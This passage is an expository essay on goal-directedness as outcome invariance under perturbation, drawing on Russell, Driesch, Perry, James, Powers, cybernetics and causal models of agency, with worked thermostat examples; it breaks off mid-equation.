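# Goal-directedness as reaching the same outcome under perturbation: persistence, plasticity and directive correlation

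## What persistence and plasticity mean

A system is goal-directed when its behaviour tends towards a particular end. A hunting falcon is goal-directed, and so is a missile that follows an aircraft through its turns. Philosophers have argued since Plato and Aristotle about what goal-directedness is. One answer is that a system has a goal when it reaches the same end state from varied starting points and despite obstacles. An observer can check for this without first deciding whether the system has a mind. Biologists developed this view early in the twentieth century, and it gained ground in the 1940s, when engineers were building machines that corrected their own course.

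A clear example, from Lee and McShea's *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (2020), is a homing torpedo that steers by the sound of a target ship. It finds a course to the hull whether a crew launches it from the south of the ship or from the west. If the noise of a passing pod of whales draws it off course, it turns back towards the ship once the whales have gone.

The *outcome* here is the torpedo reaching the ship. An outcome is a state of the world, or of the system, that the system's behaviour helps to bring about. It is distinct from the behaviour itself, which here is a series of rudder movements. The whales are a *perturbation*, a change in conditions that would alter the outcome if the torpedo did not change its behaviour. The new turn of the rudder is *compensation*, a change in behaviour that cancels the perturbation's effect on the outcome. *Plasticity* means reaching the same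 outcome from different starting points or by different routes. *Persistence* means returning to a course towards the outcome after a disturbance, within some range of disturbances. *Outcome invariance* means that the outcome stays the same, or nearly so, across a stated range of conditions.

McShea and Babcock (2024) point out in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* that a thrown ball has no persistence, because if a gust deflects it, it lands somewhere else. A bacterium swimming towards food also constantly veers off course, partly because of the water's drag and partly because it steers poorly, but it recovers and on average keeps moving to where the food is denser. Persistence and plasticity are closely related, since a torpedo that whales have pulled aside is in much the same position as one launched from that spot. Lee and McShea still distinguish the two, and their numerical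 measures of them turn out to be partly independent.

Persistence and plasticity have a definite meaning only relative to an outcome and a range of conditions. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, includes the outcome and the range in his definitions. The torpedo is plastic with respect to reaching the ship, but not with respect to reaching a fixed point on the chart or arriving at noon, because where and when it arrives depend on the launch and the ship's movements. Its persistence is also limited, since it fails if it is launched too far away to detect the ship's sound or if a detour uses up its fuel. The outcome can also be a state to maintain. The human body keeps its temperature near 37°C through sudden changes in the surrounding air, though not through every change.

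Tugby counts something as a disturbance only if it would have prevented the outcome had the system not compensated. A ripple too weak to push a torpedo off course is therefore not a disturbance, and hitting the target despite the ripple is not evidence of persistence. To establish persistence, an observer has to find out what would have happened without the correction.

### Russell's five marks

In *The Directiveness of Organic Activities* (1945), the Scottish marine biologist E. S. Russell gathered examples of goal-directed activity from behaviour, physiology and growth, and drew from them five general marks of such activity. He offered the marks as rules that normally hold. *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* (2018) is an abridged version of the chapter that contains them.

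1. Action normally stops at the goal. A beetle on its back struggles until it is upright, but if someone gives it an object to cling to, it stops struggling at once.
2. Short of the goal, action usually continues. The northern flicker, an American woodpecker, commonly lays five to nine eggs. In 1883 a collector in Massachusetts took an egg a day from one bird's nest, always leaving one behind, and the bird laid seventy-one eggs in seventy-three days.
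3. The action may vary. *Stentor*, a single-celled animal that lives attached to a surface, will bend away from a stream of irritating particles. If they keep coming it reverses the beat of its cilia, then contracts into its tube, and in the end breaks loose and swims off. Russell put compensation between methods under the same mark, as when a wound heals on schedule although one of its two repair processes has failed.
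4. Different beginnings and different routes can lead to the same goal, so that the end state is more constant than the way of reaching it. A newt that has lost the lens of its eye grows another from the upper edge of the iris, a tissue that plays no part in forming the lens of the embryo.
5. Conditions limit the activity but do not determine it. A flatworm shrunken by long starvation, if an experimenter cuts it in two, rebuilds itself as two tiny but whole worms, using up its own depleted tissue to do so.

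Russell recognized that these marks do not all carry the same weight. He distinguished goal-directed activity by active persistence, the use of alternative means, and success in the face of difficulties. Coming to a definite end is not enough, since a stone that rolls downhill also stops at the bottom, and Russell granted that a lifeless system may reach the same stable equilibrium from different starting points.

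The fifth mark has the weakest support. The starved flatworms show that the food supply does not fix the form of the regenerated animal, but another physical condition, such as the state of the worm's own tissues, could still fix it.

Russell's best evidence is probably an experiment on the blood of rabbits. A rabbit that has lost blood makes new red cells until the count is back to normal, and a mammal that has too many red cells after a transfusion destroys the surplus. But when the experimenter bled a rabbit and quickly replaced the lost blood, neither process began. The response therefore depends on whether the red cell count is off its normal level, not on bleeding or transfusion alone.

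### From vital force to observable pattern

Half a century before Russell's book, the German embryologist Hans Driesch found the same pattern, contrary to his expectations. In 1888 Wilhelm Roux had killed one of the two cells of a newly divided frog's egg with a hot needle, and the surviving cell grew into half an embryo. This fit Roux and August Weismann's theory that the egg contains a complicated structure and that each division of the nucleus splits this structure, leaving each cell with only its share to build from.

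Three years later, Driesch tried a similar experiment on sea urchins, which he described in *The Science and Philosophy of the Organism*, lectures published in 1908. He shook two-cell embryos until one cell died or the two separated. At first the isolated cell divided as half an embryo would, forming a hemisphere of eight cells where a whole embryo has sixteen. That evening the hemisphere had some two hundred cells and its edge bent inwards a little, but Driesch still expected half an animal. By the next morning a complete miniature sphere was swimming in the dish, and it developed into a small but whole larva. Later he pressed eggs between glass plates so that the first eight cells lay in a single sheet instead of two rings of four, and these eggs also produced normal larvae.

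The outcome here is a whole larva, and the missing or displaced cells are the perturbations, but the result depends on the species and the conditions. The American zoologist T. H. Morgan repeated Roux's experiment and found that the surviving frog cell makes half an embryo if it is left undisturbed, but can make a whole one if the experimenter turns it over.

Driesch concluded that living things involve some factor beyond physics and chemistry, a view called vitalism. He argued by elimination. If a machine inside the embryo built the larva, every fragment that can form a whole larva would have to contain the complete machine. But these fragments come in many sizes and overlap, so there would have to be complete machines inside one another at every point and on every scale. He also argued that a machine cannot remain itself when someone removes or rearranges its parts at will. Driesch had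 already rejected chemical explanations, and he took the remaining factor to be a real element of nature. He called it *entelechy*, a word he borrowed from Aristotle.

An argument of this form is only as good as its list of alternatives. It also depends on what happens when an experimenter divides an embryo, not just on the embryo reaching a constant end. Driesch used the word "equifinality" for cases in which an animal gets from the same starting point to the same end by different routes. For example, the polyp *Tubularia* has three ways of rebuilding its head after losing one of its two new rings of tentacles. He remarked that many people would take equifinality as a proof of vitalism, but he declined to argue in "this easy way". Elsewhere in the lectures, he said that evidence of purposeful adaptation proves only teleology (the existence of ends in nature), which is a broader idea. So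 one could already accept the pattern without accepting the entelechy.

The American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry did so in 1917. Perry, in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, set out to study purpose as an objective phenomenon, something open to inspection from outside. He began by discarding mere tendency. Cooling water tends to become ice and a slowing body tends to come to rest, but in neither case do the earlier stages happen for the sake of the last one. Living things do something more, which he called complementary adjustment and summed up as

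E + R = C

where E is the action of the environment, R the response of the organism, and C the result. E varies independently, R varies with E, and C stays constant. In the simplest form, which Perry called compensatory adjustment, disturbances of 1, 2 and 3 meet responses of −1, −2 and −3, and the sum is always zero. Growth needs a slightly different version, since a growing organism is heading for a state it has never been in. There the sums form an orderly series that climbs to a last term, whatever the environment contributes at each step. A bird that flies south in autumn fits a third version, in which the response begins before the cold has done any harm and only the whole journey offsets the whole winter.

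Perry tested the formula on lifeless things. A candle flame doesn't qualify, because it regains its shape after a gust only once the gust has stopped and the original causes are operating as before. The flame does nothing to offset the wind. A house with a furnace and a thermostat qualifies, because a change in temperature sets off a process that cancels it. Perry didn't think it mattered that people designed the thermostat. The torpedo also qualifies, because when the whales have gone it is in a new place and on a wrong heading, and it would miss the ship if it held that heading.

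Yet Perry did not think any of this amounted to purpose in the strict sense. Given the rule, the stimulus determines the response. The result is constant, but the response does not occur *because of* the result. He preferred to keep the language of purpose for behaviour that the organism can modify, though he allowed that using it more widely would not be nonsense.

Russell's own position was harder to classify. *Russell, Edward Stuart* (Nicholson, 2024) explains that Russell rejected both the view of organisms as machines and the vitalists' immaterial agency, and chose the word "directiveness" because it sounded neutral. He claimed to accept directiveness as a fact and to offer no hypothesis about its basis. But he also wrote that an element of "drive, effort or striving" separates living activity from everything inorganic, and critics could fairly ask what this element added.

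The biologist P. B. Medawar raised this question in a review, *Directive Behaviour* (1945), in The Spectator. Russell had proposed a law that disturbing an organism's normal structure usually sets off activities that "are directive towards" restoring it. Medawar suggested striking out those words, so that the law would say the activities restore it. He held that this would remove only a "gratuitous concept", and that the law would then serve for chemistry with a change of subject matter. He was nearly right, but his version leaves out cases of failure. Russell's salmon, which leaps at a waterfall until it falls back exhausted, is engaged in activity directed towards getting up the fall, even though it never gets up.

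Later writers mostly shared Medawar's distaste for the extra ingredient and Russell's conviction that the pattern is real. Vital forces had come to look metaphysically suspect, and they could not explain why torpedoes and thermostats, which are not alive, show the same pattern. Appealing to a designer's intentions risked circularity because, as Tugby observes, it explains one teleological notion by another. Persistence and plasticity, terms associated with Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel, avoid this circularity because their definitions mention only causes, disturbances and results.

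Persistence and plasticity also help with an old worry, discussed in Tugby's *Teleology*, that explaining a present event by a future one makes causes run backwards. A sound-guided torpedo turns because of the sound reaching it now, whether or not it ever hits the ship. McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness*, can therefore call a bacterium or a sunflower goal-directed without supposing that it contains a spirit or entelechy.

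### Goals and functions

Having a goal is different from having a function, although everyday speech confuses the two. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives the example of a stag's antlers. We can sensibly ask what the antlers are for, but not what their goal is, because antlers do not do anything that could head towards an outcome or stray from it. Almost any trait can have a function, but only behaviours and processes, or the systems that carry them out, can have goals. The goal of a swallow's flight south is to reach a warmer climate, and we can equally well call this the swallow's goal. The function of a trait or behaviour cannot always be restated as a function of the whole organism.

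When a behaviour has both a goal and a function, the two are often the same. Attracting a mate, for example, is both the goal and the function of a bird's courtship dance. But they can differ, as the philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1973 using the example of freshwater plankton that change their depth over the course of a day. Experiments with artificial lights show that this behaviour keeps the light around the plankton roughly constant, and Wright took that to be its goal. He thought its function was to secure a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha corrects the biology, since the benefit is more likely to be escape from predators, but he accepts that the goal and function differ. An experimenter finds the goal by changing conditions and watching what the animal holds steady. This does not reveal the function, which on the standard theory is the effect for which natural selection favoured the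 behaviour.

Some philosophers define a part's function as its contribution to a goal of the whole system. On that view, shivering has the function of warming the body because keeping a steady temperature is one of the body's goals. Because this definition relies on the idea of a goal, it cannot explain what a goal is.

Persistence and plasticity have other meanings in neighbouring fields. Lee and McShea warn that in the study of random walks, "persistence" means a tendency to keep moving in the same direction as before. A bacterium swimming in a straight line away from its food is highly persistent in that sense, but not at all in the sense that concerns goals. In developmental biology, "plasticity" usually means that the same genetic endowment can yield different forms in different surroundings, as with amphibious plants that grow one way on land and another in water. That is close to the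 reverse of the meaning here, because the end result varies. Perry used "plastic" for behaviour that an organism can modify, so he could refuse to apply it to the automatic adjustments that later writers used as their standard examples of plasticity.

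## Why the outcome, and not the action, must stay constant

The definitions of persistence and plasticity let a system's behaviour vary but require its outcome to stay the same. William James (1890) gave the classic illustration of why in *The Principles of Psychology*. Iron filings fly straight to a nearby magnet, but if someone covers its poles with a card, they press against the card for ever and never travel round its edge to reach the metal. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet when nothing stands in the way, but if a wall separates them, he climbs it or finds another way past. The two cases look alike without the card and the wall, but Romeo changes his path as often as he must to reach a fixed end, while the filings follow a fixed path that leads to the magnet only if nothing happens to block it.

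James made the same comparison with air bubbles and a frog under water. Bubbles rise from the bottom of a pail, but if they meet an upside-down jar, they stay trapped beneath it. A frog in the same position also swims straight up, but when it meets the glass, it explores, goes back down, and comes out around the rim.

The card, the wall and the jar change the surroundings, but another of James's examples changes the animal. If an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the right foot wipes it off. If the experimenter then amputates that foot, the stump moves uselessly, and in many frogs, after a pause, the left foot wipes off the acid. The physiologists Pflüger and Lewes argued that a trigger mechanism could not do this, since the right-hand trigger of a shotgun does not fire the left barrel when the right one is empty. James left open whether they were correct, and he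 noted that sometimes the stump just keeps moving through the air. But he took a standard of evidence from the case. Physiologists hesitate to credit a frog's spinal cord with intelligence until they have altered the machinery and found that the useful result stays the same.

James thought that a fixed end with varying means was the mark of a mind. Later writers on persistence and plasticity kept the pattern but dropped that inference, partly because the pattern also appears where no one suspects a mind. Russell took one example, a healing wound, from the surgeon Alexis Carrel. Two tissues close the wound. The connective tissue underneath contracts and shrinks the exposed area, while epithelial cells, which form the surface of the skin, move in from the borders and multiply to cover the rest. The open area shrinks along an exponential curve. If something stops either tissue from doing its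 part, the other speeds up and the curve does not change, so the wound not only closes but closes on the same schedule. "The result alone is invariable," Carrel wrote. Russell quoted no measurements, so it is hard to know how closely the curves agree.

An animal can also compensate for a physiological failure by changing its behaviour. When experimenters remove a rat's pituitary gland, its thyroid becomes less active and its body no longer keeps itself warm enough, so the rat builds a much bigger nest. A dung beetle normally rolls its ball with its long hind legs. If it loses them, it uses its middle legs and the stumps, and if it loses the middle legs too, it pushes with the end of its abdomen. But if it loses only its front legs, it is helpless, because no other part of its body can supply their thrust.

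### A heater at full and at half power

In each of these cases, something besides the action affects the outcome, so the action and the outcome cannot both stay constant. A small calculation makes this exact.

Suppose that the temperature of a room is

y = d + u

where d is the warmth from outside and u is the warmth that the heater adds, both in degrees. The target is 20, and d is 5, 10 or 15 depending on the day. A heater fixed at u = 10 gives room temperatures of 15, 20 and 25. A controller that uses u = 15, 10 and 5 gives 20 every time. On a day when d = 10, both heaters run at 10 and both rooms are at 20, so a record of that day cannot show which is which. The difference appears only when d changes. The fixed heater then has a constant action and a varying outcome, and the controller has a varying action and a constant outcome.

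This is Perry's E + R = C, measured in degrees. The response varies, but it follows a fixed rule, u = 20 − d, so someone might still look for the constant in the behaviour. A heater that stored a list of three settings and looked them up according to the weather would follow that rule perfectly.

Now halve the heater's power, so that y = d + u/2. The table gives the room temperature in each case.

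| | d = 5 | d = 10 | d = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full power, fixed setting of 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Full power, settings of 15, 10, 5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Half power, fixed setting of 10 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Half power, old settings of 15, 10, 5 | 12.5 | 15 | 17.5 |
| Half power, new settings of 30, 20, 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The stored list now misses the target every day. A system that still reaches 20 must use settings of 30, 20 and 10, which follow a different rule, u = 40 − 2d. So neither the action nor the rule linking the weather to it has to stay constant. The fixed heater reaches 20 on the warmest day by luck, as it did before on the middle day.

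Counting the heater's power as part of the situation restores a constant rule for the action. If b is the fraction of full power, the rule u = (20 − d)/b covers every case in the table. Any deterministic system follows some fixed rule if its situation is described in enough detail. But someone has to rewrite this rule whenever a new factor comes in, such as an open window or a roomful of guests, by working out what setting would bring the room to 20. Knowing that the room stays at 20 lets a person predict the setting for a combination that has never occurred, which a list of past settings alone does not. An ordinary thermostat also doesn't need to measure d or b, since it can raise the setting while the room is below 20 and lower it while the room is above.

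The critic is right that whether a rule has "changed" depends on how one describes it. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) develops this point and traces a version of it to Lotfi Zadeh, who remarked in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. Whether a *policy* (a rule that assigns actions to situations) counts as adaptive depends on which changes in behaviour people have agreed to treat as adaptation. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That seems too strong for the heater. An observer has to choose an outcome and a range of conditions, but can then use a thermometer to check whether the room stays at 20.

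The changes in setting also show how the setting affects the temperature. When the outside warmth drops by 5 degrees, the successful controller on half power raises its setting by 10, so anyone who knows the target can work out that each unit of the setting now adds half a degree. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves a more general theorem. For almost all decision problems that meet its assumptions, if we know the best policy under every mixture of a certain class of changes to the environment, we can recover the causal structure and probabilities of everything that feeds into the agent's *utility*, the measure of how good an outcome is for it. A system that kept doing as well as possible through all those changes would therefore have to respond in a way that reflects how its surroundings produce the outcome.

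### Agents as systems that would act differently

Halving the heater's power changes what an action does. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. They contrast agents with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. Similarly, the fixed heater produces the right outcome on a day when d = 10, but it would not adjust if d were different.

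Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse goes right, its chance of finding the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it goes left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose that experimenters put the cheese on the right only one time in ten, and that the mouse learns this over many trials. Its best choice is now to go left, which again gives 0.70. Left is also best if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice gets worse, so that the mouse slips three times in four. If both things change, it should go right again. The best action reverses each time, and the best chance of success stays at 0.70.

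Kenton and colleagues also use changes of this kind to separate an end from the means to it. The mouse might be adapting to the ice because it cares which square it stands on, or only because its position affects its chance of finding cheese. Experimenters can test this by breaking the link between position and cheese. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a means. Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure built from such tests correctly identifies the decisions in a system and what those decisions are for. The proof assumes, among other things, that every agent always chooses the best available policy and that experimenters can alter any link. Few animal experiments come close to meeting either condition.

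A system can adapt its policy without keeping its outcome constant. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit, another of their examples, will change its price if customers become more sensitive to it, but its profit may still fall. Such a system consistently does as well as conditions allow. Similarly, if the heater's highest setting is 25, then on half power with d = 5 it can warm the room only to 17.5, but a controller that chooses that setting is still compensating as far as it can.

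More surprisingly, their definition does not count an existing thermostat as an agent, because it would not adapt if someone converted the heater to cool the room. When the room was cold, the thermostat would raise the heater's setting and make the room colder. Joslyn's *Semantic Control Systems* (1995) describes control as actively maintaining a stable state against disturbances, and adds that this requires the controller's actions to be appropriate. After the conversion, the thermostat would work as before, but its actions would no longer be appropriate.

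Kenton and colleagues point out that the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the conversion, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. They say the same about most programs trained by reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards. The training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy usually would not adapt by itself. For thermostats, saying which changes they can compensate for seems more informative than a plain yes or no. A thermostat can compensate for changes in the weather and for a weaker heater, but not for a heater that works in reverse.

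Two later papers revise the definition. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that the procedure depends on how one draws the causal model. It finds that the same mouse is an agent if the model includes separate variables for how the cheese and the ice behave, but not if the model leaves them out. They replace the yes-or-no answer with a degree. Their measure is how much better one can predict what a system does by supposing that it pursues a given outcome with some level of competence than by guessing at random. In a simpler version without ice, a mouse that sees the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards it scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, as does any system whose behaviour cannot affect the outcome.

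This measure uses only the conditions that actually occur. If d is always 10, the fixed heater gets the highest possible score for pursuing 20 degrees, just as the controller does. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that deliberate changes like those Kenton and colleagues use might separate a system's true goals from outcomes that only happen to accompany them.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, address a different loophole. Anything counts as an agent if we suppose it is indifferent between all outcomes, because then all its actions are equally good. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its policy differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms in the model. The rock and the fixed heater fail this condition. The condition is still weak, because a single change of policy satisfies it,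 and that change does not have to help with anything if the supposed goal is indifference.

Jørgensen and colleagues are mainly interested in groups. In an "actor-critic" program, one part chooses the action that a second part rates highest, and the second part tries to make its ratings match the actual reward. Neither part maximises the reward, yet the program as a whole seems to. They argue that this is because a simpler model with a single reward-maximising agent faithfully represents the pair. Carrel's wound is similar in that each tissue's contribution varies, and only the two together close the wound on schedule.

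### What a search for causes finds

Statisticians also look for what stays constant when conditions change, but in how a variable depends on its causes rather than in the outcome reached. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) describes a method for finding the direct causes of a chosen variable. The method uses data from several environments to search for sets of other variables such that, given their values, the chosen variable has the same distribution in every environment. The direct causes form such a set, provided that nobody has interfered with the chosen variable itself. Other sets may pass too, so the method accepts only the variables that belong to every set that passes.

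In one example, biologists knocked out genes one at a time. The activity of the gene YMR321C varied more in the experiments with knockouts than in those without. But for any given level of activity in a second gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant. YPL273W is therefore a plausible cause of YMR321C's activity.

We can apply this idea to the heater, with the setting u as the target and a controller that measures the weather. While the heater is on full power, u = 20 − d holds in every environment, so the constant relation is between the setting and the outside warmth. If we add days on half power, this relation no longer holds in every environment, and we have to include the heater's power to get a constant one. These answers are correct, but we can learn from them only what triggers the heating and not what it is for, because the room temperature comes after the setting and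 is not one of its causes.

When the room temperature is the target, the method finds no causes, even though d and u both cause the temperature (y = d + u). The temperature is 20 in every environment whether or not we take anything else into account, so the empty set passes the test, and the method accepts only variables that belong to every passing set. The method is designed to leave out causes that it cannot establish, so this is not a mistake. But the better a controller keeps the outcome constant, the less its effect shows up in the outcome data. Peters and colleagues also exclude feedback loops that pass through the target, so their guarantees do not cover the temperature of a room whose thermostat measures that temperature.

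Much work on causal inference assumes that the mechanisms in a system are independent, so that changing one leaves the others as they were. For example, altitude affects air temperature in the same way in every country, however mountainous the country is. Kenton and colleagues draw the more general lesson that an agent's policy violates this assumption. Halving the heater's power also changes the rule that links the controller's settings to the weather. This makes stable causal laws harder to find, but it is the evidence that the system has a goal.

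### Rats in mazes and infants watching

In 1930 the psychologist D. A. Macfarlane tested whether rats learn a maze as a chain of movements, in which the feel of each movement triggers the next. He trained rats to swim through a flooded maze, then added a raised floor so that they had to wade or run. The rats kept to the route they had learned, whereas rats that had learned only a chain of swimming strokes should have got lost. This counts against a chain of particular muscle movements, but not against a more abstract habit such as "left, then right, then right", because the route stayed the same.

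A plus-shaped maze can distinguish a habit of turning one way from a tendency to head for a place. Goodman (2021) reviews the history of these experiments in *Place vs. Response Learning*. In the 1940s, Edward Tolman's laboratory started rats from either the north or south arm, with food in the east or west arm. In one task, the food was always in the same arm, so the rats had to turn right from one start and left from the other. In the other, the experimenters moved the food so that the same turn always led to it. The rats learned to go to the same place much faster than they learned to make the same turn, and Tolman concluded that heading for the goal was the simpler disposition.

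Hugh Blodgett and a colleague then designed a version in which both solutions work, because the rat always starts from the same arm and the food is always in the same place. During training, a rat that has learned a turn behaves exactly like a rat that has learned a place, so every training run is like a day with d = 10. In what later became the usual form of the test, the experimenter then starts the rat from the opposite arm. The rat's usual turn now takes it to the wrong arm, and it has to turn the other way to reach the place where the food was.

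Over the following years, different laboratories found that rats could favor either solution. Which one a rat favors depends on how much training it has had, what it can see from the maze and how emotionally aroused it is, among other things. Learning places relies mainly on the hippocampus, and learning turns relies mainly on the dorsolateral striatum. So a hungry rat that runs to its food without a mistake may be keeping its outcome constant or only its action, and watching more of the same runs will not show which.

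Human infants seem to interpret what they see in terms of outcomes before they can talk. In 1995 György Gergely and colleagues showed twelve-month-olds an animation in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to reach a larger circle. They repeated it until the infants lost interest, and then took the barrier away. The infants looked longer when the small circle made the same jump without the barrier than when it went straight to the large circle, although the jump was familiar and the straight path was new. Researchers usually interpret longer looking as a sign that an event is unexpected. Infants who had first seen the circle jump when the barrier was not in its way showed no such difference in looking time.

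The circle reaches its destination in both endings, so an expectation about the outcome alone cannot explain the result. The infants seem to have also expected the circle's movement to suit the obstacles.

In 1998 Amanda Woodward separated the outcome from the movement more directly. Nine-month-olds repeatedly watched an actor reach for one of two toys, and Woodward then swapped the toys' positions. In some trials the actor reached to the same side and grasped a different toy, and in others she reached to the other side for the same toy. The infants looked longer when the actor grasped a different toy. They did not show this pattern when an inanimate object about the size of an arm touched the toy instead. Woodward found a weaker version of the effect at five months and repeated the result for a human hand at six months.

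These experiments concern how observers attribute goals, and observers can be wrong. They show that humans track outcomes from early in life, which helps explain why James's contrast seems obvious, but they cannot show that his account of goals is correct.

### Powers's test for the controlled variable

The control theorist William T. Powers turned the idea into a general experimental procedure, which he described in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973). The experimenter guesses which variable a system is keeping constant, works out how far a disturbance would move that variable if nothing opposed it, and then applies the disturbance. If the variable moves about as far as predicted, the guess was wrong. If it moves much less, the experimenter looks for whatever opposed the disturbance and checks that it came from the system.

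We can test the heater by raising the outside warmth from 10 to 15. With the fixed heater, the room warms from 20 to 25. An ideal controller keeps it at 20 by lowering the setting from 10 to 5. A real controller might let the room warm by 0.5, to 20.5, a tenth of the uncontrolled rise. The size of this remaining rise depends on the feedback gain, which is roughly the strength of the correction.

Powers also turned the test into a game. One player arranges four coins on a table to satisfy a condition he keeps secret. The other player moves the coins and watches which moves the first player corrects. Each move he leaves uncorrected rules out every condition it would have broken. Several candidate conditions may survive for a long time, especially if they are nearly always satisfied together. Choosing between outcomes that occur together is a separate problem.

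One objection to looking for goals in constant outcomes is that many things stay constant for reasons unconnected with the system. The test helps with this objection. While a cat hunts in a living room, the chairs stay where they are, but keeping them there is not the cat's goal. If we push a chair, it moves as far as we would expect, and the cat does nothing about it. A heavy wardrobe hardly moves when we push it, but we would have predicted that without the cat. The sun also keeps to its course during the hunt, but nobody can disturb it, so we cannot run the test, and its steady course is no evidence about the cat.

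A harder case is a room that stays at 20 degrees because of the neighbours' heating. The temperature resists disturbances, but the room's own heater isn't the cause. To detect this, the experimenter has to switch the heater off and repeat the test. If the room still stays at 20 degrees, something other than the heater is keeping it there.

Even blocking a process can mislead an experimenter when the system has a backup. Suppose a wound closes on schedule when its contraction is blocked, and another does the same when its epithelial cells are blocked. Both processes may still matter, because each may compensate for the loss of the other. To find out, the experimenter has to block both together or check whether each one speeds up when the other fails.

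Powers thought that a system holds a perception constant, not a state of the outside world. Suppose a lamp next to the thermostat warms its sensor by 3 degrees. With d = 10 and the heater on full power, the controller lowers the setting from 10 to 7, which brings the reading back to 20 and the room down to 17. The lamp would have raised the reading to 23 if nothing had opposed it, so the reading is a controlled variable by Powers's test. The lamp had no direct effect on the air in the rest of the room, but the controller made that air 3 degrees colder.

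This describes the thermostat well, and it applies to any system that corrects its errors by sensing them, because such a system cannot respond to an error it doesn't sense. It is less clear that the account can leave out the outside state. Someone sitting in the room will feel cold, find the lamp and move it, and the room will return to 20. Powers could reply that the feeling of cold is another perception, which the person is now controlling. But the person's sense of cold and the thermostat's reading can both go wrong, in different ways, and when they work properly they agree because both track the temperature of the room. An outcome, as defined earlier, can be a state of the system or of the world. As long as the sensor is accurate, the reading and the room temperature both stay constant, and they differ only when something like the lamp disturbs the sensor.

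## Feedback as the source of constant outcomes

A thermostat and a homing torpedo both work by negative feedback, in which the gap between the present state and the target drives behaviour that narrows the gap. The founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, held that negative feedback makes behaviour goal-directed. On their view, a torpedo has a ship as its goal because the remaining error in its course moves its rudder.

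The field took its name from the mathematician Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948), but its main statement about goals is an earlier essay, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on an anti-aircraft device that had to predict where an enemy plane would be when the shell arrived.

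### A classification of behaviour

Rosenblueth and colleagues study how an object's output (the changes it produces in its surroundings) depends on its input (the outside events that affect it), leaving aside its internal structure. They define behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. This definition covers almost everything, so they narrow it by a series of divisions.

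"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" first separates active from passive behaviour. In active behaviour, the object supplies the energy for what it does, as a torpedo does when it turns its propeller. A thrown stone is passive because all its energy comes from the throw. A soaring bird is also passive because it uses energy that stays in the air around it.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls active behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a goal, which it defines as a final condition in which the object reaches a "definite correlation", in time or space, with some other thing or event. A torpedo's contact with a ship is such a condition. A roulette wheel is designed to behave without purpose. A clock serves its owner's purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its hands don't move towards any final condition. A gun can help someone hit a target, but it will fire just as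 well at random.

Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that "may be interpreted" is vague. They defend the idea of purpose by pointing to voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink from a glass chooses to bring the water to his mouth, not which muscles will contract or in what order. They suggest that physiologists had learned so little about voluntary movement from stimulating the motor areas of the brain because the electrode triggers a movement without a purpose.

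They next divide purposeful behaviour into behaviour with feedback, which they call teleological, and behaviour without it. The feedback they mean is negative, so signals from the goal hold back movements that would otherwise go past it. Engineers also speak of positive feedback, in which part of a device's output is added back to its input, as in some amplifiers. A snake striking at a frog shows purposeful behaviour without feedback, because the strike is so fast that nerve impulses probably could not travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles in time to change it.

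The essay is not quite consistent here, because it also holds that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, which would leave the snake's class empty. Its reason is that some signal from the goal must direct the behaviour at some time, and the snake does see the frog before it strikes. But the essay defines feedback as control by the remaining error, and seeing the frog beforehand is not that kind of control. Later critics and followers took up this strict definition, which is more specific about how a system reaches its goal.

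Feedback behaviour may or may not be predictive. An amoeba follows the source of a stimulus, but there is no evidence that it predicts where a moving source will go. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is about to be. Rosenblueth and colleagues call this first-order prediction, since the cat has to foresee only one path. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone, and shooting with a bow requires a higher order still. Rosenblueth and colleagues guess that rats and dogs cannot make third- or fourth-order predictions and that this may be part of what separates humans from other mammals, but they report no experiments to test this.

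The 1943 scheme's main attraction was that it applies to both machines and organisms. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* concedes that each division picks out one interesting feature and leaves a shapeless remainder. The division by energy seems the least helpful. It classes a vulture gliding down to a carcass as passive, so the question of the bird's purpose never comes up, however well it steers. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, an early survey of the field, treats energy as irrelevant because feedback loops carry information.

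### How feedback holds an outcome steady

The heated room shows how control by error keeps an outcome nearly constant. As before, y is the room's temperature, d the warmth from outside and u the warmth that the heater adds. Let r be the target, and suppose that the controller sets the heater in proportion to the gap:

y = u + d

u = G(r − y)

G is the *gain*, the number of degrees the heater adds for each degree by which the room falls short. Putting the second equation into the first gives y = Gr − Gy + d, and collecting the terms in y gives

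y = (Gr + d)/(1 + G)

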